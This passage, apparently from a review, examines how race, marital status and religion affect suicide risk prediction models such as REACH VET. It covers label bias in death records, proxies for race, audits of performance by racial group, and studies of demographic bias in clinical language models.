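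The reference group doesn't explain everything, because separated veterans had about 1.5 times the odds of married ones in Yin and colleagues' data. Those figures are unadjusted and cover all kinds of VA patients, while Kessler and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as income and homelessness and studied only people who had just left a psychiatric ward. Married people may have to be more severely ill to enter such a ward than people whose marriages have just broken down. If so, married inpatients would be an unusually ill group of married people. Yin and colleagues also found that being married added more risk among veterans whose records identified them as lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender than among other veterans.

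The estimates for religion are also inconsistent. In the small regressions, veterans with no religion had 20% to 30% lower odds than Protestants other than Baptists over six and twelve months. In Yin and colleagues' data, veterans with no known religion had about 35% higher odds than a similar group of Protestants. Differences in adjustment, the patients studied and the treatment of missing data could all contribute.

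The religion field also measures religious life poorly. It records affiliation but not attendance, so someone who goes to Mass every day and someone who last went as a child can both appear as Catholic. If regular worship or the support of a congregation protects people from suicide, affiliation would capture that only weakly. Neither study tested whether attendance would improve a model.

### Why homelessness looked protective

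As in REACH VET, homelessness lowered the predicted risk in the small regressions, with odds ratios mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Kessler and colleagues explain that homeless patients have a high suicide rate, but it is lower than a model would predict from their many other risk factors.

Suppose that one in 1,000 patients with a home and no risk factors dies by suicide, and that depression, alcohol dependence and an earlier attempt each double the risk. A patient with a home and all three risk factors would have a risk of 8 in 1,000. If the rate among homeless patients with all three is 5 in 1,000, a regression without interaction terms would need a multiplier of about 0.6 for homelessness to match the data. Homelessness would then look protective, even though these homeless patients are five times as likely to die by suicide as patients with a home and no risk factors.

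Homelessness is a risk marker here, which in epidemiology means a variable that helps predict an outcome whether or not it causes it. Changing a causal risk factor would change the outcome. A model can use either kind of variable, but only a causal factor is a useful target for treatment. Bipolar disorder added little to the predictions, but Kessler and colleagues point out that treating it better might still prevent suicides.

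Race may also be a marker for differences in gun ownership, social ties or who goes to the VA for care, and a model that included direct measures of these might gain little from adding race. The same applies to marital status, which may stand in for living alone, a recent loss or money problems.

### Adding the variables and measuring the difference

*External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model* (2023) comes closest to comparing one suicide model with and without these variables. The researchers refitted a model from Vanderbilt on the records of US Navy personnel, then added detailed race and ethnicity, marital status, education, aptitude test results, rank, time in service and codes for brain injury.

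Adding the variables left the AUC at the Navy's clinics unchanged at 0.92. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.62 to 0.66. It responds more than the AUC to changes among the highest-scoring patients. Because the researchers added all the variables together, it is impossible to tell whether race or marital status contributed to the gain.

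Some of the gain may not carry over to new patients either. A detailed combination of race, ethnicity, rank and time in service can come close to identifying a person, so a model may learn to match individuals across visits. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model at one clinic, where the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.58. It was 0.01 at other clinics among people who had never visited the first.

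The study also shows how much the importance of race depends on the data and on how race is coded. Race was the fourth most important predictor in the original civilian model. After the researchers refitted the model to Navy records, the same simplified race variable fell to 1,248th out of 1,631. Yet the Navy's own race variable, which has 24 categories, ranked 15th in the updated model. The ranking method tends to favour variables with many categories, which may partly explain the higher rank.

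*Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (De Hond, van Buchem and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison, though for depression rather than suicide. Of the 16,159 patients starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy, 437 were diagnosed with depression within a month. White patients were twice as likely as Asian patients to be diagnosed (3.2% against 1.6%), but adding race and ethnicity to the model left the AUC at 0.74. The model already included earlier depression, antidepressant prescriptions and mental health referrals, which probably provided most of the useful information.

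Adding race did not improve calibration either, and the model underestimated Black patients' risk. But fewer than 20 Black patients had received a diagnosis, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit for them.

Other plausible predictors besides race also add little to a large model. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested four additions for veterans involved in the legal system: family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide screening and an earlier attempt that caused injury. They made the model slightly worse. Information that the record doesn't already contain can help much more. At Vanderbilt, Wilimitis and colleagues combined the existing model's scores with patients' answers to face-to-face questions about suicide. For attempts within 30 days, the AUC was 0.73 for the model alone, 0.82 for the questions alone and 0.87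 to 0.89 for the two combined.

A variable can change which patients a model flags without improving its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients overall. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026), a model of admissions from the emergency department had an AUC of 0.84 with or without race, but adding race lowered sensitivity for Black patients from 54% to 43%. Such a change is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy.

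### Cancer registries without psychiatric records

Race and marital status have the most influence in models that don't include psychiatric history. Several research groups have built nomograms to predict suicide among people with cancer. A nomogram is a chart that assigns points to a patient's characteristics and converts the total into a probability. The groups used data from SEER, a US cancer registry programme that records race and marital status but not depression or earlier suicide attempts.

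*Quantifying Suicide Risk in Prostate Cancer* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 176,730 men, 314 of whom died by suicide. In the model, a White man's hazard of suicide, meaning his risk at any given time, is 5.75 times that of an otherwise identical Black man. A married man's hazard is 72% lower than that of a separated, divorced or widowed man. The model's points are proportional to the logarithm of these ratios, so being White rather than Black adds nearly twice as many points as having cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body rather than localised cancer. The concordance index, a version of the AUC for survival times, was 0.70 in the validation data.

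Du and colleagues found a lower suicide risk in Black men with prostate cancer, but their discussion then explains why the risk is higher, citing poverty, stigma and racism. A clinician who read the discussion and then used the chart would get contradictory messages about Black patients.

The racial difference is also based on very few deaths. The confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 13, and its width suggests that only about six of the men who died in the training data were Black. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting suicide risk factors* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes even fewer suicides among Black patients. Of its 199,135 patients with thyroid cancer, 169 died by suicide, and four of those were Black. The model gives Black patients a hazard 89% lower than that of White patients, but the width of the interval implies that only one of the four was in the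 training data. The other three would then be in the test data, where they would make up 0.08% of the Black patients. The suicide rate among White patients in the whole study was 0.09%, so the large difference that put race on the chart may be mostly due to how the data happened to be split.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues judged that only 13% of the studies that developed suicide or self-harm models had enough data. Having too little data most affects coefficients that depend on small groups.

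Neither nomogram study reports how well its model would predict suicide without race or marital status. These variables may well improve predictions from registry data, because the registry contains little other relevant information. But a hospital that treats cancer patients usually has their psychiatric records too, and the registry studies don't show that race or marital status would still help a model that included those records.

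The table lists the variables that developers made available to each suicide model. Some of them may have little or no weight in the final model.

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Marital status | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REACH VET, first version | yes | yes | no |
| Veterans after psychiatric discharge (Kessler and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| Veterans' neural network (Yin and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
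| Vanderbilt (Wilimitis and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
| US Navy, updated version | yes | yes | no |
| Prostate cancer (Du and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Thyroid cancer (Zhou and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |

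## How does bias enter a model, with or without these variables?

A model can be biased even if it leaves out race, religion and marital status. Here, a model is biased with respect to a group if it systematically overestimates or underestimates that group's risk. Much of this bias comes from data that record some people's illnesses and deaths less accurately than others', so it can affect models with or without these variables, though not always in the same way.

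### Suicides recorded as something else

Developers train suicide models on the causes of death that coroners and medical examiners certify. Sometimes an official cannot tell whether an overdose or a fall was deliberate, and certifies the death as accidental or undetermined. If the death was a suicide, it is then wrongly labeled as a non-suicide in the training data. If these errors are more common in one group than in another, the data have label bias.

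If a group's true suicide rate is r and officials recognise a share s of its suicides, then

recorded rate = s × r

Suppose two groups have the same true suicide rate, but officials recognise 90% of suicides in one and 60% in the other. A model that includes group membership and is fitted to these records will estimate the second group's risk as a third lower than the first's. An audit would not reveal the error, because it would compare the predictions with the same faulty records.

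*Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* gives the numbers of US deaths certified as suicide or as undetermined from 2003 to 2005. The last two columns are calculated from its counts.

| Group | Suicides | Undetermined deaths | Undetermined deaths per 100 suicides | Share of suicides recognised if every undetermined death was a suicide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 80,235 | 10,962 | 14 | 88% |
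| Black | 5,707 | 1,856 | 33 | 75% |

The higher ratio among Black people may mean that officials miss more of their suicides, but it does not prove this, because some undetermined deaths are accidents. The psychiatric records are another reason to suspect it. Evidence of a psychiatric history was uncommon in undetermined deaths and most common in White suicides. Officials look for signs of intent, such as a history of depression, so they may be less likely to recognise the suicide of someone who was never diagnosed.

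The evidence is weaker for American Indian and Alaska Native people. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, a report from the US violent death reporting system, gives their rate of undetermined deaths in 2021 as 4.8 per 100,000 people, compared with 2.1 among White people. But their recorded suicide rate is also high, so undetermined deaths may not be unusually common relative to suicides. In the 2019 edition, the rate of undetermined deaths was 3.9 among Black people and 2.0 among White people, although Black people have the lower recorded suicide rate.

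Undetermined deaths can explain only a small part of the difference between Black and White suicide rates. Even if all of them were suicides, correcting the labels would lower the ratio of White to Black suicides by 14%. The same correction would reduce the White-to-Black odds ratio among the veterans studied by Yin and colleagues from 3.9 to about 3.3. Misclassification alone could produce the whole gap only if officials missed about three in four suicides among Black veterans and none among White veterans. Suicides certified as accidents would add to the error, but their number can't be estimated from these counts.

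The best-known case of label bias comes from general medicine, and the model did not use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients got lower scores than White patients who were no sicker, because the health system had spent less on Black patients in the past, according to the summary in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

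The algorithm predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong outcome to predict. A suicide model trained on recorded attempts could have a similar fault, because an attempt enters the data only if the patient reaches medical care and staff record it as deliberate.

### Gaps in medical records

The same recording errors affect predictors. Earlier self-harm is one of the most common predictors in suicide models, and most models get it from diagnostic codes. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much self-harm those codes miss.

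Of the 1.3 million veterans in their sample, 1.85% had a code for self-harm. The researchers trained an algorithm to estimate the probability of self-harm for each of the rest. Four reviewers then searched the charts of 97 uncoded veterans, chosen to cover nearly the whole range of probabilities, and found documented self-harm in 39. After adjusting the algorithm's probabilities to match the chart findings, the researchers estimated that codes capture 23.4% of documented self-harm (confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

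The estimate depends on fewer than a hundred charts and a broad definition that included punching walls and other objects. The VA also tracks suicidal behaviour with a separate reporting template, so its staff know about more cases than appear in the codes. But a model that uses only codes would miss most of this history. If staff don't record whether an injury was deliberate, it is often coded as an accident.

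Miscoding a suicide attempt can greatly lower a patient's risk score. In the first version of REACH VET, an attempt two weeks earlier tripled the predicted odds. If staff had coded the attempt as an accidental poisoning, the patient would have received none of that increase.

If codes missed the same share of self-harm in every group, earlier self-harm would be a weaker predictor for everyone. Kumar and colleagues' estimate covers veterans as a whole, so it does not show whether the share differs by race, but it does suggest that coding depends on the kind of case. When the researchers assumed that the coded cases were a random sample of all cases, the algorithm estimated self-harm among uncoded veterans at 1.65%. When they allowed some kinds of self-harm to be more likely to be coded than others, the estimate was 8.77%, or 6.18% after the adjustment.

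There is more direct evidence that diagnosis varies by race. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which clinicians more often diagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients and a mood disorder in White patients with similar symptoms. In one outpatient clinic, Black patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis were more likely than White patients to screen positive for fairly severe depression. A depression diagnosis raised a patient's REACH VET score by 0.377, so a patient with undiagnosed depression would not get that increase.

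Unequal access to care may also bias a model. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health care, and that clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat them when they do get care. The researchers suggest this is one reason their models predicted suicide poorly in these groups, but they did not test it.

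Unequal records are a reason to include race in a model, while label bias is a reason to leave it out. If a Black patient with no diagnosis is more likely to be ill than a White patient with no diagnosis, a model with an interaction between race and diagnosis could correct for the difference. But if officials miss a larger share of suicides among Black people, a race term would build that error into every Black patient's score. When the data have both problems, a developer cannot tell from the fitted weights how much each contributes.

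### Few deaths, and predictors that mean different things

The largest group has the most influence on a model's weights, as men did in REACH VET. Boudreaux and colleagues describe data from seven US health systems that included 1,240 suicides. A group with 3% of those suicides would have had 37, far too few to estimate separate weights for 313 variables.

Suppose 10% of survivors have a risk factor that doubles the odds of suicide. Among 37 people who died, about seven would have it, compared with four if it had no effect. A difference of three deaths could easily be chance, and a penalised regression would probably discard a separate term for that group.

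This matters more because predictors don't always have the same meaning in every group. Suppose the risk factor doubles the odds in the majority and has no effect in the smaller group. A model with a single weight would multiply the predicted odds by about 1.96 for everyone with the risk factor, including patients in the smaller group, whose actual odds are no higher for having it.

Use of mental health services could indicate different levels of risk in different groups. Among people with good access to care, someone who has never seen a psychiatrist is usually fairly healthy. Among people with poor access, someone who has never seen one may have an untreated illness. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a case in which spending had this problem, because the same cost indicated more illness in a Black patient than in a White one.

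Words can also differ in meaning between groups. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a systematic review, describes work by Rahman and colleagues (2022), who used text models to find probable suicides among undetermined deaths from investigators' accounts in 37 US states. The models did this much better for Black people when they used race-specific accounts, and then performed about as well as for White people. This suggests that investigators describe the suicides of Black and White people differently, and that a model trained on everyone together mostly picks up the descriptions of White deaths.

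A model that leaves out race applies the same weights to every racial group. Adding interaction terms between race and the other predictors lets those weights differ by group, but estimating the terms requires enough deaths in the smaller group.

### "Unknown" as a category

Race and religion are often missing from medical records. *Before the Labels* (2026) examines a dataset of hospital notes about suicidal behaviour in which religion was unspecified or unobtainable for 54.6% of patients. Developers often handle such gaps by making "unknown" a category with its own weight. The category then contains information about how the hospital collected the data, as well as about the patient.

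For example, a patient who arrives unconscious after an overdose cannot tell a clerk their religion. If this happens often, "religion unknown" will predict a poor outcome even if religion itself has no effect. The high odds of suicide among veterans of unknown race in Yin and colleagues' data may have a similar explanation.

A predictor such as "religion unknown" can stop working when the hospital changes its routines. If clerks start asking every patient about religion, the patients still recorded as "unknown" will differ from the "unknown" patients in the training data, but the model will apply the old weight.

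*Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a related problem in a model built to identify patients whose emergency records mentioned earlier self-harm. One of the model's most important predictors was an "unspecified" entry in the risk factor field. When the researchers restricted the data to patients whose self-harm history was known, this entry was no longer among the top predictors. It had probably identified visits with incomplete paperwork rather than patients with a particular risk.

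Missing race data can also change an individual's score. If the first version of REACH VET treated unrecorded race as a third group, as its coefficients suggest, leaving race unrecorded lowered a White veteran's score by 0.584 points and raised a Black veteran's by 0.118.

### Why a model without race is not blind to it

Even if developers delete race from a model, other variables can carry much of the same information. Each of these proxies may be weak, but together they can identify a patient's race fairly reliably. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients are Black, so the odds that a given patient is Black are 0.25.

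| Proxy | Black patients | Other patients | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Has public insurance | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Has had psychiatric care only in the emergency department | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

If the three proxies are independent within each group, the odds that a patient with all of them is Black are 0.25 × 6 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5, or a probability of 82%.

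The model doesn't have to guess anyone's race as a separate step. When developers remove a variable and refit the model, the weights of correlated variables change to make up for it. Suppose that a score includes race and one other predictor, x:

score = b × race + c × x

If race is removed, the weight on x changes from c to

c + b × d

where d is how much the expected value of race changes when x rises by one unit. This is exact for linear regression and roughly right for logistic regression.

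In the first version of REACH VET, being White rather than non-White added 0.702 to a veteran's log-odds. Suppose x is the share of White residents in a veteran's neighbourhood, and the probability of being White is 70 percentage points higher in an all-White neighbourhood than in one with no White residents. Removing race would then raise the weight on x by about 0.702 × 0.7 = 0.49. This would give a veteran in a 90% White neighbourhood about 1.5 times the odds of an otherwise identical veteran in a 10% White neighbourhood, on top of any difference x already made. A Black veteran in the White neighbourhood would get the same increase, because the model would in effect be using his neighbours' race in place of his own.

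Experiments confirm that models can infer patients' race from clinical data that don't state it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit references to race from clinical notes and trained models on what remained. The models could predict patients' self-reported race, but human experts given the same notes could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced racial bias in treatment decisions. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that models could identify race from X-rays, which seem unrelated to race, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

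The models in these experiments were trained to predict race. A suicide model is trained to predict recorded suicides, so it will use the racial information in its predictors only as far as this improves its fit to them. If race adds nothing once the clinical predictors are in the model, b is close to zero and removing race changes little. Proxies matter most when race has a large weight, as it did in REACH VET, or when the outcome is biased, as cost was.

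The wording of notes can also affect predictions without revealing a patient's race. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) added stigmatising sentences to clinical notes and gave them to language models. A single sentence worsened the models' treatment decisions, and the effect grew with more sentences, up to seven. Sentences that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms did the most harm. If clinicians write such sentences more often about one group, that group will get worse recommendations even when the notes never mention race.

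### Language models that read the whole note

Developers can at least find and delete the race term in a regression, but a language model processes a note with billions of weights, none of which is specific to race. The word "Black" or "divorced" can influence its answer through many of those weights. Researchers therefore test language models by changing only the patient's stated demographics and comparing the answers.

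The largest such experiment, by Omar and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,000 emergency cases to nine language models. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), each case appeared with 32 patient backgrounds, and the models produced over 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, recommendations for a mental health assessment rose six- to sevenfold for some LGBTQIA+ groups. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

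Bias in a suicide model could lead to too many flags as well as too few. An unnecessary mental health assessment may be harmless, but it can stigmatise a patient who came in with chest pain or distract staff from the physical problem.

Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) compared four language models on psychiatric cases. The diagnoses changed little with race, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black. Deleting the explicit label from a note would not have solved the problem, because the models also proposed worse treatment when race was only implied.

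McCalla and colleagues found much larger effects on diagnosis, but only when the symptoms were ambiguous. They wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients with signs of an eating disorder and gave them to ten models. When the description clearly met the criteria for anorexia, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whatever the patient's background. When it was ambiguous, they diagnosed major depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latino and Latina patients and 25% of White patients. All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White ones, and in 720 attempts, none diagnosed it in a White woman.

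Clinicians tend to underdiagnose anorexia in both Black patients and men, but the models gave that diagnosis to men more often than to women, so they did not simply copy clinicians' prejudices. The size of the effect of race is partly due to the format, which required each model to name a single diagnosis. A model gives the same answer whether it rates depression as slightly more likely than anorexia or as certain, so a small shift caused by the patient's race can change many answers.

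Suicide risk judgments are usually closer to the ambiguous cases than to the clear ones. Bias can also enter a model less obviously, through its inputs. If a hospital used a language model to extract diagnoses from notes and then fed them into a regression that did not include race, the regression could still treat Black and White patients with the same symptoms differently.

Telling a model to ignore demographics doesn't fully work. In a 2026 study, Aljohani and colleagues gave this instruction to ten openly available models and asked them to rate how urgently children in an emergency department needed care. The researchers added one phrase to each case about the patient's background, such as race, language, insurance or housing. This changed the rating in 16.0% of cases for one general-purpose model and 5.3% for a version of it that they had trained on triage cases. Larger models and models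 built for medicine were not consistently more stable. Some of the rating changes may be due to extra text of any kind, because the comparison cases had no added phrase.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies that looked for racial or ethnic bias in these models, and ten of them found it.

A child's race should not affect how urgently a broken arm needs treatment, but race and marital status carry some information about suicide risk, so a suicide model's answer can change with them without being wrong. The first version of REACH VET would fail this kind of test by design, because changing a patient's race from non-White to White doubled the predicted odds. For a suicide model, the test measures how much the stated characteristic influences the score. Judging whether that influence is too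 large requires comparing the scores with actual outcomes.

Religion has been studied much less than race. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, added a sentence such as "The patient is Catholic" (or "Muslim" or "atheist") to 2,364 medical exam questions and gave them to nine models. These three descriptions changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +1.2 percentage points, and few of the changes were statistically significant. All three lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, the most accurate model, by less than one point. Stating that the patient was heterosexual had effects of about the same size, so much of the loss may come from adding an irrelevant sentence. Stating that the patient was homosexual lowered accuracy more, by up to 7.2 points. The main test left out psychiatric questions, and a separate test on those varied only sexual orientation, so neither shows whether religion affects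 how a model judges mental illness.

None of these clinical experiments varied marital status. The suicide-risk test in *HALF* (2025) doesn't vary it either; it rewrites social media posts with 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. The nearest evidence is from outside medicine. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) analysed what language models write about people with South Asian identities, in formats such as to-do lists. The models tended to associate married people with virtue and single people, especially women, with social failure. A model with such associations could overestimate how much being unmarried raises a patient's suicide risk, but this has not been tested.

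## Do suicide models work equally well for different groups?

Suicide models do not always work equally well for different groups. A 2021 audit found that two models that predict death by suicide ranked the risk of American Indian and Alaska Native patients only slightly better than chance and missed nearly all the suicides of Black patients. Most audits of models that predict suicide attempts have found smaller racial differences or none. These results are hard to reconcile, partly because some depend on fewer than ten deaths in the groups of most concern.

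### The 2021 audit

Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente Washington and colleagues published the audit in *JAMA Psychiatry*. According to Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021), the data covered 13,980,570 outpatient mental health visits in seven US health systems from 2009 to 2017. The 768 patients who died by suicide within 90 days of a visit had made 3,143 visits in the 90 days before their deaths.

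The researchers fitted two models, a penalised logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used the visits of a random half of the patients to fit the models and tested them on the other half. Both models could use race and ethnicity as predictors. According to MDedge, a medical news site, they could also use interactions between race and predictors such as earlier suicide attempts.

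In this table, the counts and rates cover both halves of the data, and the AUCs come from the test half.

| Race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
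| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

For the logistic regression, the 95% confidence interval was 0.815 to 0.840 for White patients, 0.513 to 0.686 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and 0.598 to 0.681 for patients of unrecorded race.

The differences in sensitivity were larger. If a health system flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, the logistic regression would catch 62.2% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients (interval 59.2% to 65.0%), 27.5% among patients of unrecorded race (21.0% to 34.7%) and 10.0% among Black patients (0% to 23.0%). The random forest would catch 52.8% for White patients, 29.3% for patients of unrecorded race and 6.7% for Black patients. With only the top 5% flagged, its sensitivity was 41% for White patients, 7% for American Indian and Alaska Native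 patients and 3% for Black patients.

The result for patients of unrecorded race is worrying because they had the highest suicide rate. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrust the health system or have too little contact with it for staff to record their race.

### Why knowing patients' race didn't fix the models

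Coley's team expected the random forest to perform better across racial groups because it can detect interactions that nobody specified in advance. It did no better for Black patients and only slightly better for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

A simple race term cannot improve the ranking within a racial group, and there were too few deaths to estimate useful interaction terms for the smallest groups. The 21 American Indian and Alaska Native visits probably came from about five people, and only some of those people were in the training half.

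The models failed Black patients in a different way. The logistic regression ranked Black patients against one another fairly well, with an AUC of 0.775. If scores followed bell curves, flagging the top-scoring 10% of Black patients' visits would give a sensitivity of about 40% at that AUC. But the audit used one threshold for all patients. The recorded suicide rate per visit was about a fifth as high for Black patients as for White patients, so a model that includes race would tend to give Black patients lower scores, and few would reach the threshold. Including race may therefore have lowered the sensitivity for Black patients.

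Lower scores could still be accurate on average if the recorded rates are right and stay the same, but rates change. *Validation of a self-harm prediction model in black youth* (2026), a study of more than 380,000 Black young people in eight health systems, reports that the suicide rate among Black people aged 10 to 24 rose from 8.2 to 10.7 per 100,000 between 2018 and 2023. A race term fitted to data that end in 2017 would not reflect that increase.

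### How little a handful of deaths can establish

The sensitivities for Black patients are based on very few visits. The figures of 10.0%, 6.7% and 3% match three, two and one visits out of 30, which is about half of the 65 visits in the table. If the denominator was 30, the two models' sensitivities at the top 10% differed by one visit.

The 30 visits probably came from about seven people, since each person who died had made an average of about four visits in the preceding 90 days. The published interval of 0% to 23% is almost exactly what results from treating the 30 visits as 30 different people. But a patient's records change little from one week to the next, so a model will often flag all of that patient's visits or none of them, which makes the real uncertainty larger than the published interval.

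Suppose the model flagged one of the seven people. The upper end of the 95% interval is the sensitivity s at which a result this poor would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − s)⁷ + 7s(1 − s)⁶ = 0.025

The first term is the probability of finding none of the seven, and the second is the probability of finding exactly one. Solving the equation gives an upper limit of 58%, and a similar calculation gives a lower limit of 0.4%. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly as high as the 62% for White patients.

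Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true sensitivity for Black patients were 62%, the model would find no more than one of seven people about 1.4% of the time. The audit is good evidence that the model worked less well for Black patients, but it gives little information about the size of the difference.

The interval narrows slowly as deaths accumulate. In each row of this table, the model finds half of the people who died.

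| People who died | People the model found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 40 | 20 | 34% to 66% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 47% to 53% |

An audit needs nearly 400 deaths in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 50% and 40%. Coley's whole dataset of almost 14 million visits probably included about 16 Black patients who died by suicide.

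### Attempt models in the same health systems

Recorded suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, so audits of attempt models have more data. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) used records from seven health systems over the same years as Coley's audit. It used nearly the same 14 million mental health visits to predict deaths, and added visits to general doctors by patients with a mental health diagnosis.

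A logistic regression with about 100 predictors predicted suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit with AUCs of 0.830 to 0.861 across the known racial and ethnic groups. Models with about 1,500 predictors improved the AUC by at most 0.011 in any of these groups. A random forest had its lowest AUCs for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.823) and for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (0.805), but most of the confidence intervals overlapped.

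In the test data, an attempt followed about 2,100 of the Black patients' mental health visits, but suicide followed only about eight. Shortreed and colleagues did not calculate intervals for their death models among Black, American Indian or Pacific Islander patients because there were too few deaths. The study is therefore good evidence that attempt models can rank patients about equally well in different racial groups, but it cannot confirm or refute Coley's findings about deaths in the smallest groups.

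Kaiser Permanente Washington uses a model in its clinics to predict suicide attempts. Kaiser Permanente reports that an audit found no racial or ethnic disparities in the model's performance, but its announcement, like the summary of REACH VET 2.0, gives no figures by group.

The questionnaire model in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* predicts attempts within a year from adolescents' answers to 13 questions about depression, suicidal thoughts and earlier attempts. It doesn't use medical history or demographic variables. The AUC was 0.79 for Black patients (interval 0.76 to 0.83) and 0.82 for White patients (0.79 to 0.85), a difference that could easily be chance. With 200 attempts among Black patients and 261 among White patients, the study would probably have detected a gap as large as the one Coley found for American Indian patients. Patients'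 own answers may be less affected by unequal access to diagnosis than medical records are, although attempts are still identified from hospital codes.

*Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* also found similar error rates and calibration for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who take opioids.

Comparing a model's performance by race alone can miss differences between men and women of the same race. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* tested models at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, on 1.2 million outpatients and on smaller groups of psychiatric emergency patients and inpatients. Racial differences varied by setting. Among outpatients, the AUC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, while in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. The models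 did consistently better for men than for women. When the researchers grouped patients by both race and gender, the outpatient model worked better for White men than for White or Hispanic women on every measure, and its PPV was higher for Black men than for Black women.

### Two death models with better results

The outcome alone does not explain the disagreement, because not every model of suicide death shows large racial gaps. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) found similar performance across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It used 2,069,170 emergency visits with a mental health or self-harm diagnosis, 899 of which preceded a suicide within 90 days. The AUC was 0.823 (interval 0.810 to 0.836), and the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk included 34.8% of those that preceded a suicide.

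The difference from Coley's audit has two plausible explanations. Every patient in the emergency study had just received a diagnosis, so unequal access to diagnosis may have mattered less. The study may also have had too few deaths to detect a gap. If Black patients made up 2% of the visits before a suicide, as in Coley's data, they would have accounted for only about 19 of those visits.

The clearest contrast concerns American Indian patients. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and its local Indian Health Service facility in the southwestern United States to apply existing models to 331,588 visits. They expected the models to perform worse than they had in their original populations.

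A model from the Mental Health Research Network, which also supported Coley's audit, had an AUC of 0.81 for attempts within 90 days (interval 0.77 to 0.85), and the network's model for deaths had an AUC of 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92). The Vanderbilt model had an AUC of only 0.68 for attempts. At a threshold that caught 35% of attempts, staff would have to assess 50 visits flagged by the network's model to find one followed by an attempt, compared with 172 flagged by Vanderbilt's. The facility's existing screening identified none of the people who died.

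Haroz's AUC of 0.86 for deaths is far above the 0.599 in Coley's audit, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But Coley's figure probably depends on a few people, and Haroz's on not many more. Of 36 suicides with enough earlier data, only 18 came within 90 days of a visit at which staff could have intervened. Haroz and colleagues also studied patients in one community with a single health service, while the American Indian and Alaska Native patients in Coley's data were a small minority spread across seven health systems. A model may perform badly for a group in one place and well in another.

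### New audits from Massachusetts and Maryland

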